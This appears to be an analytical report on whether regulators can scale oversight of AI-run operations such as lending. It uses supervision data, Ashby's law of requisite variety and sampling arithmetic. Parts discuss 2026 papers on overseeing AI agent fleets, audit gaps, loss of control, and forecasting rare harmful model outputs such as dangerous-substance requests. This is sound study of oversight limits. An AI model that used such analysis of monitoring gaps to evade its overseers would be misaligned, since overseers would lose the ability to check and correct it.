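# Whether regulators' oversight capacity can scale with AI-driven operations

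## What is oversight capacity, and why might AI-run operations outgrow it?

Oversight capacity is how much checking, judging and intervening an overseer can do in a given time at a given quality. Overseers such as bank supervisors, medicines agencies, factory inspectorates and audit offices rely largely on people to read documents, question managers, look at samples and decide whether something is wrong. Firms increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for lending, trading, claims handling and customer service. An operation that runs on AI can grow when its owner rents more computers, but a regulator that wants more examiners has to fund, recruit and train them. The operation could therefore outgrow its overseers, perhaps by a very large factor.

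### What an overseer does

Oversight has four steps: setting rules, gathering information about how firms behave under them, judging that information, and intervening where something is wrong. In consumer lending, for example, a rule might require lenders to check whether borrowers can afford the repayments. To see whether a lender does this, the overseer collects its quarterly figures, its customers' complaints and a sample of its loan files. Someone then has to judge whether the bad files in the sample are stray mistakes or a sign that the affordability check doesn't work. Interventions can range from a private letter asking for a fix to a ban on new loans. Many accounts of regulation list only three functions (standards, information, changing behaviour) and leave judgement implicit. This report treats judgement as a separate step because an overseer can easily collect more information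 than its staff can assess.

Regulators write rules only occasionally, but the other three steps go on all year. Together, those three steps make up supervision, the continuing examination of firms under existing rules. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction between regulation and supervision, and gives unusually detailed figures on how supervisors divide their time at the researchers' own employer, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed had about 675 supervision staff at the end of 2014. The paper classes most of the work of its bank teams as either gathering and analysing information or following it up, by rating the firm, choosing an enforcement action and tracking whether the firm has fixed the problem.

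Staff hours spent on the largest firms in 2014 equaled about 189 full-time posts. Routine monitoring and miscellaneous duties took 113 of them, reviews across several firms took 30, formal examinations of single firms took 25, and closer looks at particular concerns took 21. The split is rough, since staff reported their own hours and the biggest category includes some work that wasn't supervision. But it fits the description of the job, which involves meeting with managers and reading internal bank reports that arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Eisenbach and colleagues list the volume of this material as a difficulty, and the teams coped by reading mainly for what had changed.

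They also did only limited testing of individual transactions. The Federal Reserve's approach makes the bank responsible for finding and managing its own risks, and supervisors check that the bank has strong processes for doing so. Oversight capacity was already scarce enough that supervisors spent much of it reviewing banks' own controls.

### A lender that grows a thousandfold

Suppose a lender employs ten officers who each decide ten loans a day, 100 in all. An examiner reads 500 of the year's files, spending an hour on each, which takes about a third of a working year. The lender then replaces the officers with an AI system that decides 100,000 loans a day. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other loan volumes and review times.

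| | Officers decide | AI decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans decided per day | 100 | 100,000 |
| Loans decided per year (250 days) | 25,000 | 25 million |
| Share of files read, at 500 a year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Examiners needed to read 1 in 50 | one third of a post | about 333 posts |

For a single lender, 333 examiners would be about half of the New York Fed's entire supervision staff in 2014.

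With human officers, the lender would have needed 10,000 of them to reach 100,000 loans a day. Hiring them would have taken years, and the regulator would have seen the growth in the lender's payroll and branch network. The need to hire slowed both sides down. With AI, the lender mostly pays for computing, while the overseer still has to hire examiners and train them. About 40 of the New York Fed's supervision staff in 2014 were new recruits in development programmes. Overseers also lose experience with particular firms when staff move on. The senior officers who led the teams at the largest firms stayed 2.3 years on average, partly by design, since rotation keeps supervisors from adopting the firm's point of view.

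The table is not a forecast, because bank supervisors don't try to read a fixed share of all files. If one model treats every applicant by the same stable method, an examiner may learn about as much from a well-drawn sample of 500 loans whether the total is 25,000 or 25 million. One model may also be easier to examine than ten officers, each with their own habits. Oversight is harder when an AI system tailors terms to each applicant, or when the lender modifies the system every week. Then there are more distinct ways to go wrong as well as more loans, and by Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics, the overseer needs a correspondingly wide range of responses.

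### AI that assists and AI that runs the operation

The lender could instead have kept its ten officers and given them software that summarises each application and drafts a recommendation. Each officer might then decide thirty loans a day rather than ten. The examiner's job would grow, but only threefold, and the number of officers would still limit the number of loans.

An AI-run operation is a regulated activity in which AI makes or carries out most individual decisions, while people set limits and watch results. Finance is heading that way, according to Rathi (2026), chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the United Kingdom. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi expects the next phase of AI to go beyond supporting financial decisions, to systems that "coordinate and transact".

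The difference affects how examiners work as well as how much they have to review. Supervisors at the New York Fed ask bankers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", and they often ask several people the same question because answers that don't match can point to a problem. An officer who uses an AI assistant can answer, but in an AI-run operation no person made the individual decision. The examiner can ask who chose the limits and who watches the results, but to learn why the system refused one applicant, somebody has to examine the system, its data and its logs. That work requires different skills from interviewing, and many examiners were not hired for them.

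An operation can be AI-run even if a person officially makes every decision. A loan officer who approves 2,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so in practice the AI decides the loans.

### The pacing problem

Concern about regulators falling behind technology is older than AI. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) traces the concern through railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. Lawyers had published two American treatises on railway law by 1858. In 1986 the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it.

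*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. In his chapter, Marchant argues that legislators write statutes as if the world won't change, and that the institutions that could update those statutes have become slower. American agencies, for instance, must produce ever more analysis before a new rule can survive in court.

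Marchant's best example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to allow it, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. In another example, Congress in 1990 tied graduated penalties to the existing limit for ozone in the air, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. The penalties no longer made sense after the agency changed the limit in 1997.

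These cases show that law can lag badly, but not that it always does, and much of the rest of Marchant's evidence on the legal side is experts in various fields saying that the law is behind. Marchant grants that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has slowed and why, and that delay can be wise while a technology's risks are unknown. The historical record is mixed. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, recount that daily telephone calls in the United States rose from 37 per 1,000 people in 1895 to 391 in 1910 before Congress regulated the business. Yet governments were meeting to regulate radio within ten years of its first demonstration, and Britain had a statute on powered road vehicles in 1861, two decades before the modern motor car. In their view, the state was involved in radio and road vehicles from the start because both used something shared and scarce,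 the airwaves or the public road.

Bennett Moses points out that people who say law can't "keep up" rarely define the phrase. Most new technology doesn't require new law. Killing with a novel device is still murder, as Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. New law becomes necessary when a technology makes new conduct possible and the old rules are missing, unclear, badly targeted or obsolete. Making an existing product slightly faster or cheaper seldom requires new law, although many such changes together can eventually alter both laws and government budgets.

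In the June 2026 speech, Rathi said that "Legislation will never keep up" and gave the example of buy-now-pay-later credit, which took about six years to come under the FCA's rules. Rathi added that the FCA had intervened before the legislation was in place and would sometimes act early again.

### Rule lag and the examination gap

The phrase "pacing problem" covers two different problems. One is rule lag, where the rules don't fit the technology. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives a recent case. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act didn't define general-purpose AI, because its drafters had in mind systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and at the end of 2023 negotiators were still fighting over how to cover such models.

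The other problem is an examination gap, where the rules apply well enough but supervisors can't examine everything the rules cover. The lender that makes 100,000 loans a day has only this problem. A duty to check affordability applies to an AI system's loans just as it did to the officers' loans, so by Bennett Moses's reasoning the lender's growth may require no new law. But the regulator still has a thousand times as many decisions to oversee.

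Writers on AI often treat rule lag and the examination gap as one problem. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) attribute the pacing problem partly to rules that arrive only after harm has occurred (rule lag) and partly to regulators who lack the expertise to audit opaque models (an examination gap). They add that both problems arise partly because a system's risk depends on its use. The same chatbot may be harmless in customer service and risky when someone uses it for mental health advice, so a one-time classification doesn't stay right. Black and Murray (2019) separate the two problems more clearly. They argue that some uses of AI escape existing rules altogether, and that there is little evidence that regulators have the capacity to evaluate all the uses the rules do cover. They offer this as a judgement, without figures.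 They also point out that auditing compliance takes different capacities from writing rules or imposing sanctions, so an agency can be good at one and lack the capacity for another.

The distinction matters because a new statute may end a rule lag but can also widen the examination gap by giving examiners one more thing to check. Marchant's chapter closes with nine possible remedies, including faster rulemaking, specialised courts, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. Most would keep rules current. None would add examiners, though one of them, self-regulation, would shift some of the checking to industry. Whether oversight can scale with AI-run operations is mainly a question about the examination gap.

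Slowing the technology down would ease both problems. Marchant thought history made that highly unlikely for anything with real economic or military value, whereas Emborg thinks policymakers give up useful options by dismissing it. If the regulator has to accept the growth, there are three ways to respond. The regulator can get more money and try to hire its 333 examiners. It can use AI itself, so that software reads all 25 million files and examiners look at the few thousand that seem odd; the FCA is already exploring something similar for wholesale markets. Or lawmakers and regulators can write rules that need less checking. With reliable data, an examiner can check a lender's whole loan book against an interest rate cap in an afternoon, while checking whether it lent responsibly takes judgement on file after file. The cap is easier to enforce, but it doesn't address the harm a lender can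 do while staying below it.

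## What does Ashby's law of requisite variety require of a regulator?

Several 2026 papers argue that human overseers can't keep up with AI, and they draw on the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, set out in 1956. Cybernetics is the study of control in machines, animals and organisations, where a regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat or a bank supervisor. Ashby's law sets a minimum on how many different responses a regulator needs to cope with a given number of different problems. The law follows from simple counting, but whether it applies to a public regulator depends on one condition in the proof.

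### A table of faults and responses

Ashby described regulation as a game. One player chooses a disturbance, which is anything that would push the outcome off course if nobody reacted. The regulator sees the disturbance and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pairing. In the table below, a lender's AI system can go wrong in six ways, the overseer has three responses, and each letter is an outcome.

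| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault 1 | **a** | d | c |
| Fault 2 | c | **a** | d |
| Fault 3 | d | c | **a** |
| Fault 4 | **b** | f | e |
| Fault 5 | e | **b** | f |
| Fault 6 | f | e | **b** |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so different faults always lead to different outcomes if the overseer sticks to one response. The proof needs this condition. An overseer who always gives Response 1 gets six outcomes from six faults and so has regulated nothing, whereas picking the bold cells limits the outcomes to a or b.

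Nobody can get a every time with this table. The letter appears once in each column, so three times in all, and it can cover only three of the six faults. Some other outcome has to cover the rest. The same reasoning works for a table of any size: one outcome can cover at most as many disturbances as there are responses. Hence

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

This is a lower bound, and a real table may be worse. If a row contains no acceptable outcome, the overseer fails on that fault however many responses are available. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for good regulation but not sufficient.

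### A worked example

Variety is easier to handle as a logarithm. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, define it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, so each doubling adds one bit. Division then turns into subtraction, and the law becomes

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(O) that of the outcomes.

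Suppose an AI-run lender can commit 1,024 kinds of misconduct (10 bits) and its overseer has 16 distinct responses (4 bits). At best, the overseer can reduce the number of different outcomes for borrowers to 64 (6 bits). If it is willing to accept only four outcomes, it needs 256 responses. If the lender then starts tailoring its terms to each applicant and the kinds of misconduct rise tenfold, the overseer needs 2,560 responses to maintain that limit.

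| Kinds of misconduct | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 (10 bits) | 16 (4 bits) | 64 (6 bits) |
| 1,024 (10 bits) | 256 (8 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| 10,240 (13.3 bits) | 16 (4 bits) | 640 (9.3 bits) |
| 10,240 (13.3 bits) | 256 (8 bits) | 40 (5.3 bits) |
| 10,240 (13.3 bits) | 2,560 (11.3 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |

To stay at four outcomes, the overseer needs ten times as many responses as before.

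An overseer doesn't need ten times the staff to produce ten times as many responses, because it can combine measures. If it can apply or withhold each of eight measures (such as a fine, a refund order or a cap on new loans), it has 256 possible combinations. Twelve measures give 4,096, so in theory four extra measures are more than enough to match the tenfold rise. In practice, somebody also has to work out which combination fits the case, and that takes skill and time.

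Combinations also add variety on the lender's side. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, points out that a system with N yes-or-no variables has 2 to the power N possible states. A lending system with ten such variables has 1,024 possible states, and an eleventh doubles the number. A system that separately adjusts the price, limit, wording and timing of each offer has many such variables. The variety of an AI-run operation could therefore grow very fast, if the combinations go wrong in different ways.

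### Powers are no use without information

The count treats a kind of misconduct that happens daily just like one that happens once a decade. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory, takes frequency into account. It equals the ordinary variety when all possibilities are equally likely and is smaller when a few dominate. If half of all cases at the lender are of one kind, and the other 1,023 kinds share the remaining half equally, the entropy of misconduct is about 6 bits instead of 10. Sixteen well-chosen responses could then, at best, bring the uncertainty of outcomes down to about 4 bits, compared with 6 bits if all the kinds were equally common. (That would be small comfort if the worst harms were among the rare kinds.)

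The law in entropy form, as Girolami and colleagues state it, is

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

The new term, H(R|D), is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always answers the same disturbance in the same way. If an overseer chooses among the 16 responses at random, it is 4 bits, which cancels the benefit of having 16 responses. Effective regulation therefore depends on H(R) − H(R|D), the mutual information between response and disturbance, which measures how closely the overseer's response depends on what went wrong.

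Under Ashby's law, an agency can fall short because it has too few powers or because, despite ample powers, it can't tell one kind of misconduct from another. An examiner who reads 500 files a year and sorts each into one of 16 categories gets at most 2,000 bits of information from them, and extra legal powers can't raise that limit.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, relates the law to Shannon's tenth theorem, an existing engineering result about messages sent over a noisy line. A second line can carry corrections, but it can't remove more error than its capacity allows. In regulation, disturbances correspond to the noise and the regulator to the correction line, so a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI systems,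 likewise concludes that regulation can fail even with a sound decision rule and strong enough powers, because the information channel has too little capacity.

### Must a good regulator model what it regulates?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant proved a related theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a system whose states occur with known frequencies and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

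The proof first supposes that, in some state of the system, an optimal regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Biasing the coin towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still toss a coin between responses that lead to the same outcome, but always picking one of them is simpler and works equally well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state of the system. Mathematicians call such a rule a mapping, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model".

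That result is much weaker than the title suggests. The mapping can send many states to one response, as when a thermostat responds the same way to every temperature below the set point. The proof does not require a financial regulator to build a replica of a lender's AI. If the same response were best in every state, the mapping would be constant and the "model" would contain no information about the lender. Conant and Ashby also allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though all of those are needlessly complicated.

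Conant and Ashby make two further points that are more useful for oversight. First, if the statistics of the system drift, the best mapping drifts with them, so someone overseeing a lender that modifies its system every week must keep updating their picture of the lender. Second, a regulator that reacts only to errors can never remove all variation, because an error has to occur before the regulator can act. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, but the cow normally responds sooner because nerves in its skin detect cold air before the blood temperature drops. Like the brain centre, a supervisor who works from customer complaints can act only after some borrowers have suffered. Testing a lending model before its release lets the supervisor act on the cause, if the tests reveal it.

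### Beer's two remedies

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, turned the law into advice for organisations. Managers who face more variety than they can handle can either amplify their own variety or reduce (Beer's word was "attenuate") the variety that reaches them.

With 10,240 kinds of misconduct and four acceptable outcomes, an overseer that relies only on amplification must go from 16 responses to 2,560. One that relies only on reduction keeps its 16 responses and ensures that only 64 kinds of misconduct reach it, for instance through rules that forbid the products in which the other kinds arise. An overseer can also combine the two, for example by increasing its responses to 256 and reducing the kinds of misconduct that reach it to 1,024.

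Supervisors already use both remedies. Federal Reserve examiners, for instance, mostly review a bank's own controls, which deal with most of the variety and leave the supervisors the remainder. This makes the supervisors dependent on those controls. Reducing variety can also discard the signal that matters. In Beer's example, the average temperature of all the patients in a hospital won't reveal that one of them has a fever.

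Beer thought societies had too few variety amplifiers. In his 1973 broadcast lectures, quoted in shiftN's *Stafford Beer's Designing Freedom*, he complained that an occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier". His attempt to apply cybernetics on a national scale produced little evidence of whether it works. He aimed to make Chilean industry "fully effective in one year", according to Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013), but a military coup intervened and his staff destroyed the computer tapes.

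Berrisford writes that a controller with too little variety can also speed up the flow of information, remove rival controllers, or divide the job among several controllers that each look after different variables, as the kidneys and liver do for the blood. Public oversight is often divided this way, with separate agencies for a lender's solvency, treatment of customers and use of personal data. Measuring a single agency's variety may therefore understate what the agencies can do together.

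### How papers of 2026 apply the law to AI

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by choosing their own sequence of actions as they go. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a point-in-time audit, if it is the only form of oversight, is "in the wrong class" for a fleet of such agents, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and gives it a C in a register that grades every claim in the paper, meaning the inference is defensible but open to challenge.

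*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that a thermostat that measures the room once a year lacks temporal variety and won't keep the room warm, however powerful the heater. How often an overseer has to look depends on how fast the system changes. If AI agents run on a fixed model with fixed permissions and do much the same tasks every month, the overseer can still learn a good deal about June from a January audit. If the agents learn from experience, or the firm keeps giving them new tools, the January audit soon carries little information about what they are doing. An audit can also lead to a lasting control, such as a spending limit that applies to every later action. The thermostat argument applies only to an overseer who relies on a single audit, unlike the New York Fed's bank teams, which have daily and weekly reports.

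Janssen's main argument, about records, fits Ashby's law better than the audit claim does. Suppose a bank runs two agents. One may read confidential files about a pending deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. An ordinary log shows that each agent took a permitted action, but not whether information from the files ended up in the message, which is what the overseer needs to know. Keeping ten times as many such logs wouldn't help. In entropy terms, they carry almost no information about the disturbance that matters, so the overseer's response can't depend on it. Janssen proposes recording where each piece of data came from and which legal category it belongs to. The July 2026 paper describes a planned experiment to test whether expert panels reach correct findings more often with such records, but it reports no results.

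Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) go further in *The CASE Framework*, which is about companies that supervise their own agents. They repeat the audit argument, but they describe earlier uses of Ashby in AI governance as qualitative and want to replace them with a condition that an engineer can check. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

Their mathematics doesn't establish this. They begin with the condition H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed the entropy of either. Every overseer therefore satisfies the condition, even one who never looks at the agents, so it can't show that humans fail.

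Their second condition can fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

Here G is the gain from aids such as automated sorting, summaries and the routing of only unusual cases to people. The formula expresses Beer's amplification, and Telukunta and colleagues want firms to block any deployment that doesn't satisfy it at the busiest moment. It makes sense if V counts states. A person who can tell 16 situations apart would then need a gain of 640 to match 10,240 kinds of behaviour. But this assumes that only one outcome is acceptable. If four are, Ashby's bound requires a gain of only 160.

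Telukunta and colleagues also assume that the variety of agents grows combinatorially while that of humans stays fixed. They call the result the zero-touch deployment paradox, meaning that the better a firm gets at releasing agents automatically, the sooner it has more than it can oversee. Pairs of agents do multiply faster than agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among 100. But a pair adds to the variety only if it can fail in a distinct way that needs its own remedy. If one circuit breaker can stop any pair that malfunctions, 4,950 pairs may need no more responses than 45. Human variety can also grow, since an agency can hire specialists or obtain new powers.

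### Does the table fit a public regulator?

The proof depends on the rule that no outcome appears twice in a column, but real overseers have responses that break this rule. If the overseer suspends the lender's licence, all 1,024 kinds of misconduct in new lending end in the same outcome, which is no new loans.

Ashby also worked out what happens when the condition fails. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to disturbances ÷ (k × responses). For a suspension, k is 1,024, and the bound no longer restricts anything. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the correction as an extra term for buffering, the variety that disappears without any tailored response. Its example is a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease its random movements but still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.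 The popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls, therefore "does not hold in general". Gershenson's *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states that popular version and illustrates it with a robot that must handle four types of screw and so needs to tell four situations apart. The robot needs to do so because each screw calls for a different action, but different kinds of misconduct often call for the same one.

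Blunt responses can also do harm, because suspending lending stops every sound loan too. If the overseer wants people to go on getting credit, "no new loans" is itself a bad outcome, and the overseer needs finer tools. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do, and they argue that the law concerns effective variety. A regulator may be willing to use its power to close a small lender. The same power over a firm that handles a large share of a country's payments adds little to the regulator's effective variety, because everyone expects the regulator not to use it. AI-run operations offer some blunt responses that are less disruptive than closure. An order to go back to last month's version of a model removes every fault that the update introduced, even if nobody has identified them.

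The table can also shrink because the overseer doesn't care about most differences. Berrisford gives the example of a thermostat. Its dial may run from 0 to 100 degrees, but the thermostat has two actions and distinguishes only two states, too cold and warm enough. Similarly, if the rule is that no borrower may pay more than the agreed price, a thousand different bugs that lead to overcharging count as one problem with one remedy, a refund. The variety of an AI-run operation therefore depends on which outcomes the overseer has decided to protect, and a broad duty such as fair treatment brings in far more variety than a price cap.

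A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes without making them good. Girolami and colleagues note that reducing entropy doesn't distinguish one predictable state from another. A regulator would score perfectly on Conant and Ashby's measure if the lender it oversees overcharged every customer by exactly the same amount. Someone has to specify which outcomes are acceptable before applying the mathematics to oversight.

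Critics have long thought that writers on society apply the law too loosely. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to design a controller. Berrisford regards its use on institutions and nations as "more art than science", partly because a large business has thousands of variables and its total variety cannot be calculated. Berrisford adds that a controller needs a tight link to its target and exclusive control over the variables in question, whereas markets, courts and rival agencies all influence the same firm. Ashby himself could be careless about such limits. He reasoned that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to no more than one man-power, and he left the claim for later testing.

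Dewhurst is right that the law is a tautology. Ashby himself said that it owes nothing to experiment, since it is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a table. The law can still show that a plan won't work, but only once someone has shown that the plan fits the table. Writers who apply the law to AI oversight usually skip that step. They would need to list the ways the operation can go wrong, group those that the same response would fix, and count the groups. This looks feasible for a narrow duty at one firm, but nobody could say what the list should contain for "the behaviour of AI agents" in general.

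The law also concerns variety rather than volume. If a fault can take four forms, two loans that share one model's fault present four possible situations, while two loans that can go wrong independently present sixteen. A faulty model that treats all its applicants alike is a single disturbance even across 25 million loans, and a single order to the lender may correct it, whereas 25 million independent faults would each need their own correction. A lender that makes a thousand times as many loans with the same model and the same products may therefore present its overseer with hardly any more variety, although someone still has to do whatever work grows with the number of loans.

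## Does the work of oversight grow as fast as the operations overseen?

The extra oversight a growing firm needs depends on the workload elasticity, the percentage by which oversight work grows when the overseen operation grows by 1 percent. If a lender goes from 25,000 loans a year to 25 million, it needs no more examiners at an elasticity of 0 and a thousand times as many at an elasticity of 1. The elasticity is close to 0 if the overseer only has to keep the share of bad loans below a limit and one stable model makes every decision. It is 1 if the public will accept only a fixed number of bad loans, however many loans the lender makes. Researchers have measured the elasticity in bank supervision, where estimates run from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

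### Checking a rate

Suppose a fraction p of the lender's decisions break the rules, and an examiner reads n decisions drawn at random. Each file is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The examiner wants that probability to be no more than 5 percent, because a clean sample is then good evidence that the true rate is below p. Setting

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solving for n gives

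n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of decisions break the rules, the examiner therefore has to read about 3,000 files and find nothing wrong. At an hour a file, that is a year's work for two examiners. The total number of decisions, N, doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 files are enough for a firm that makes a million decisions and for one that makes a billion. (A small firm needs slightly fewer, because the sample is then a noticeable part of the whole.)

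In practice the sample often has to be larger. An examiner who overlooks half of all violations needs 6,000 files. If the sample contains one violation, the examiner needs about 4,700 files in total to support the same conclusion, and if it contains two, about 6,300. A compliant lender can also fail by chance. If its true violation rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 will be clean only 22 percent of the time. But these problems multiply the work by about the same factor however large N is.

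The sample does have to be random. A lender that chooses which files the examiner sees can hide any number of violations.

### Counting violations instead

A 0.1 percent limit on violations allows a lender that makes 25,000 loans a year to make 25 bad ones, and a lender that makes 25 million to make 25,000 bad ones. Perhaps nobody would mind if each violation were a misprinted letter, but people may well object to the number if each one made a family lose its home, however low the percentage.

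If the public tolerates at most K violations a year, the highest acceptable rate is K/N, and substituting this for p gives a sample of 3N/K. The sample now grows in proportion to the number of loans. With K at 25, the examiner still reads about 3,000 files when the lender makes 25,000 loans. At 25 million loans, the sample is 3 million files, which would take 2,000 examiners, about three times the New York Fed's whole supervision staff in 2014. For the worst harms, even one violation may be too many, and the approximation fails. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single bad decision, the examiner must read 95 percent of all decisions.

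AI developers have the same difficulty when they test a model before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries while models in use process billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still occur after release. Their method measures the probability that a given query will produce the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, instead of recording only whether the model misbehaved. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a line fitted to the ten highest in a small test gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

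Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the single riskiest query were too low about a third of the time. An overseer could use the same method if it could run the lender's model as well as read its files. But forecasting from 3,000 test cases to 25 million means extrapolating by a factor of more than 8,000, and Jones and colleagues report success only up to a factor of 1,000. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

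### Many groups behind one average

The rule of three gives assurance only about the average rate of violations across everything the examiner samples from. Suppose one small product accounts for 0.1 percent of the large lender's loans, and one in ten of those loans breaks the rules. That makes 2,500 bad loans a year, but because they are only 0.01 percent of all loans, a sample of 3,000 from the whole loan book would contain none of them about 74 percent of the time. To get the same assurance about every product, the examiner needs a separate sample from each. With k groups, which may be models, products or updates, the total sample size is about 3k/p.

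A lender that updates its model every week has 52 versions a year. If the overseer wants assurance about each, it has to read 156,000 files, which takes about 104 examiners.

| What the overseer wants to establish | Files to read at 25,000 loans a year | Files to read at 25 million loans a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 0.1 percent of all loans break the rules | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 25 loans break the rules | 3,000 | 3 million |
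| Fewer than 0.1 percent break the rules under each of 52 weekly versions | all 25,000 | 156,000 |

The smaller lender makes only about 480 loans under each version, so the examiner would have to read every one. For a large lender, the total in the last row grows with the number of versions, not the number of loans.

In one real case, from hiring, an average concealed differences between groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants for 156 employers on how they played a set of online games. American regulators may investigate when one racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent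 of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the four-fifths test.

But pymetrics trained separate models for its clients, and the American guidelines apply job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues ran the test on each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants that an overseer would have missed by treating the vendor as a single group. It appeared in 10.6 percent of the 772 positions with enough data, even after correcting for the large number of tests, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

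### Evidence from bank supervisors' hours

In *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016) used Federal Reserve records of the hours supervisors spend on each bank to estimate how supervision grows with a bank's size. They matched the hours staff reported between 1998 and 2014 to the assets and confidential risk ratings of 785 bank holding companies, the parent firms of banks.

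The estimated elasticity depends on the comparison. Across different banks, hours rise by 0.96 percent for each 1 percent of extra assets. For the same bank over time, the figure is 0.68, or 0.62 if its number of legal entities also stays fixed. That last estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.4 to 0.85. Growing banks often add legal entities too, and each 1 percent increase in those adds another 0.14 percent to the hours. As a check, the economists looked at the fees that another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charges banks for supervision, and found an elasticity of about 0.7.

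At an elasticity of 0.62, a bank twice the size gets 54 percent more supervisory hours (2^0.62 ≈ 1.54). The economists' own blog post, *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), incorrectly gives the increase as 62 percent, which is the elasticity rather than the effect of doubling.

These figures describe the hours supervisors spent, which may differ from the hours the banks needed. Supervisors might spend little extra time on a growing bank because large banks are easier to supervise per dollar, or because the supervisors are short of staff. They might spend a lot because the bank's failure would do great damage. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, tried to separate these explanations with a model of how supervisors divide a limited number of hours among banks.

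Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so a simple comparison shows no benefit from extra hours. The economists therefore looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own condition, and found three. A bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need more. The largest banks in each district get 86 percent more hours than banks of similar size and risk that aren't among the largest in their own districts. Small, sound banks need an examination only every second year, so their hours drop in the year after an examination.

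By these comparisons, supervision reduces risk. In an average year, 5.3 percent of the banks failed or received one of the two worst ratings. The paper puts the effect of doubling supervisors' hours at 2.3 percentage points off that risk. (This is again a logarithmic estimate read as a percentage change, and the effect of an exact doubling is nearer 1.6 points.)

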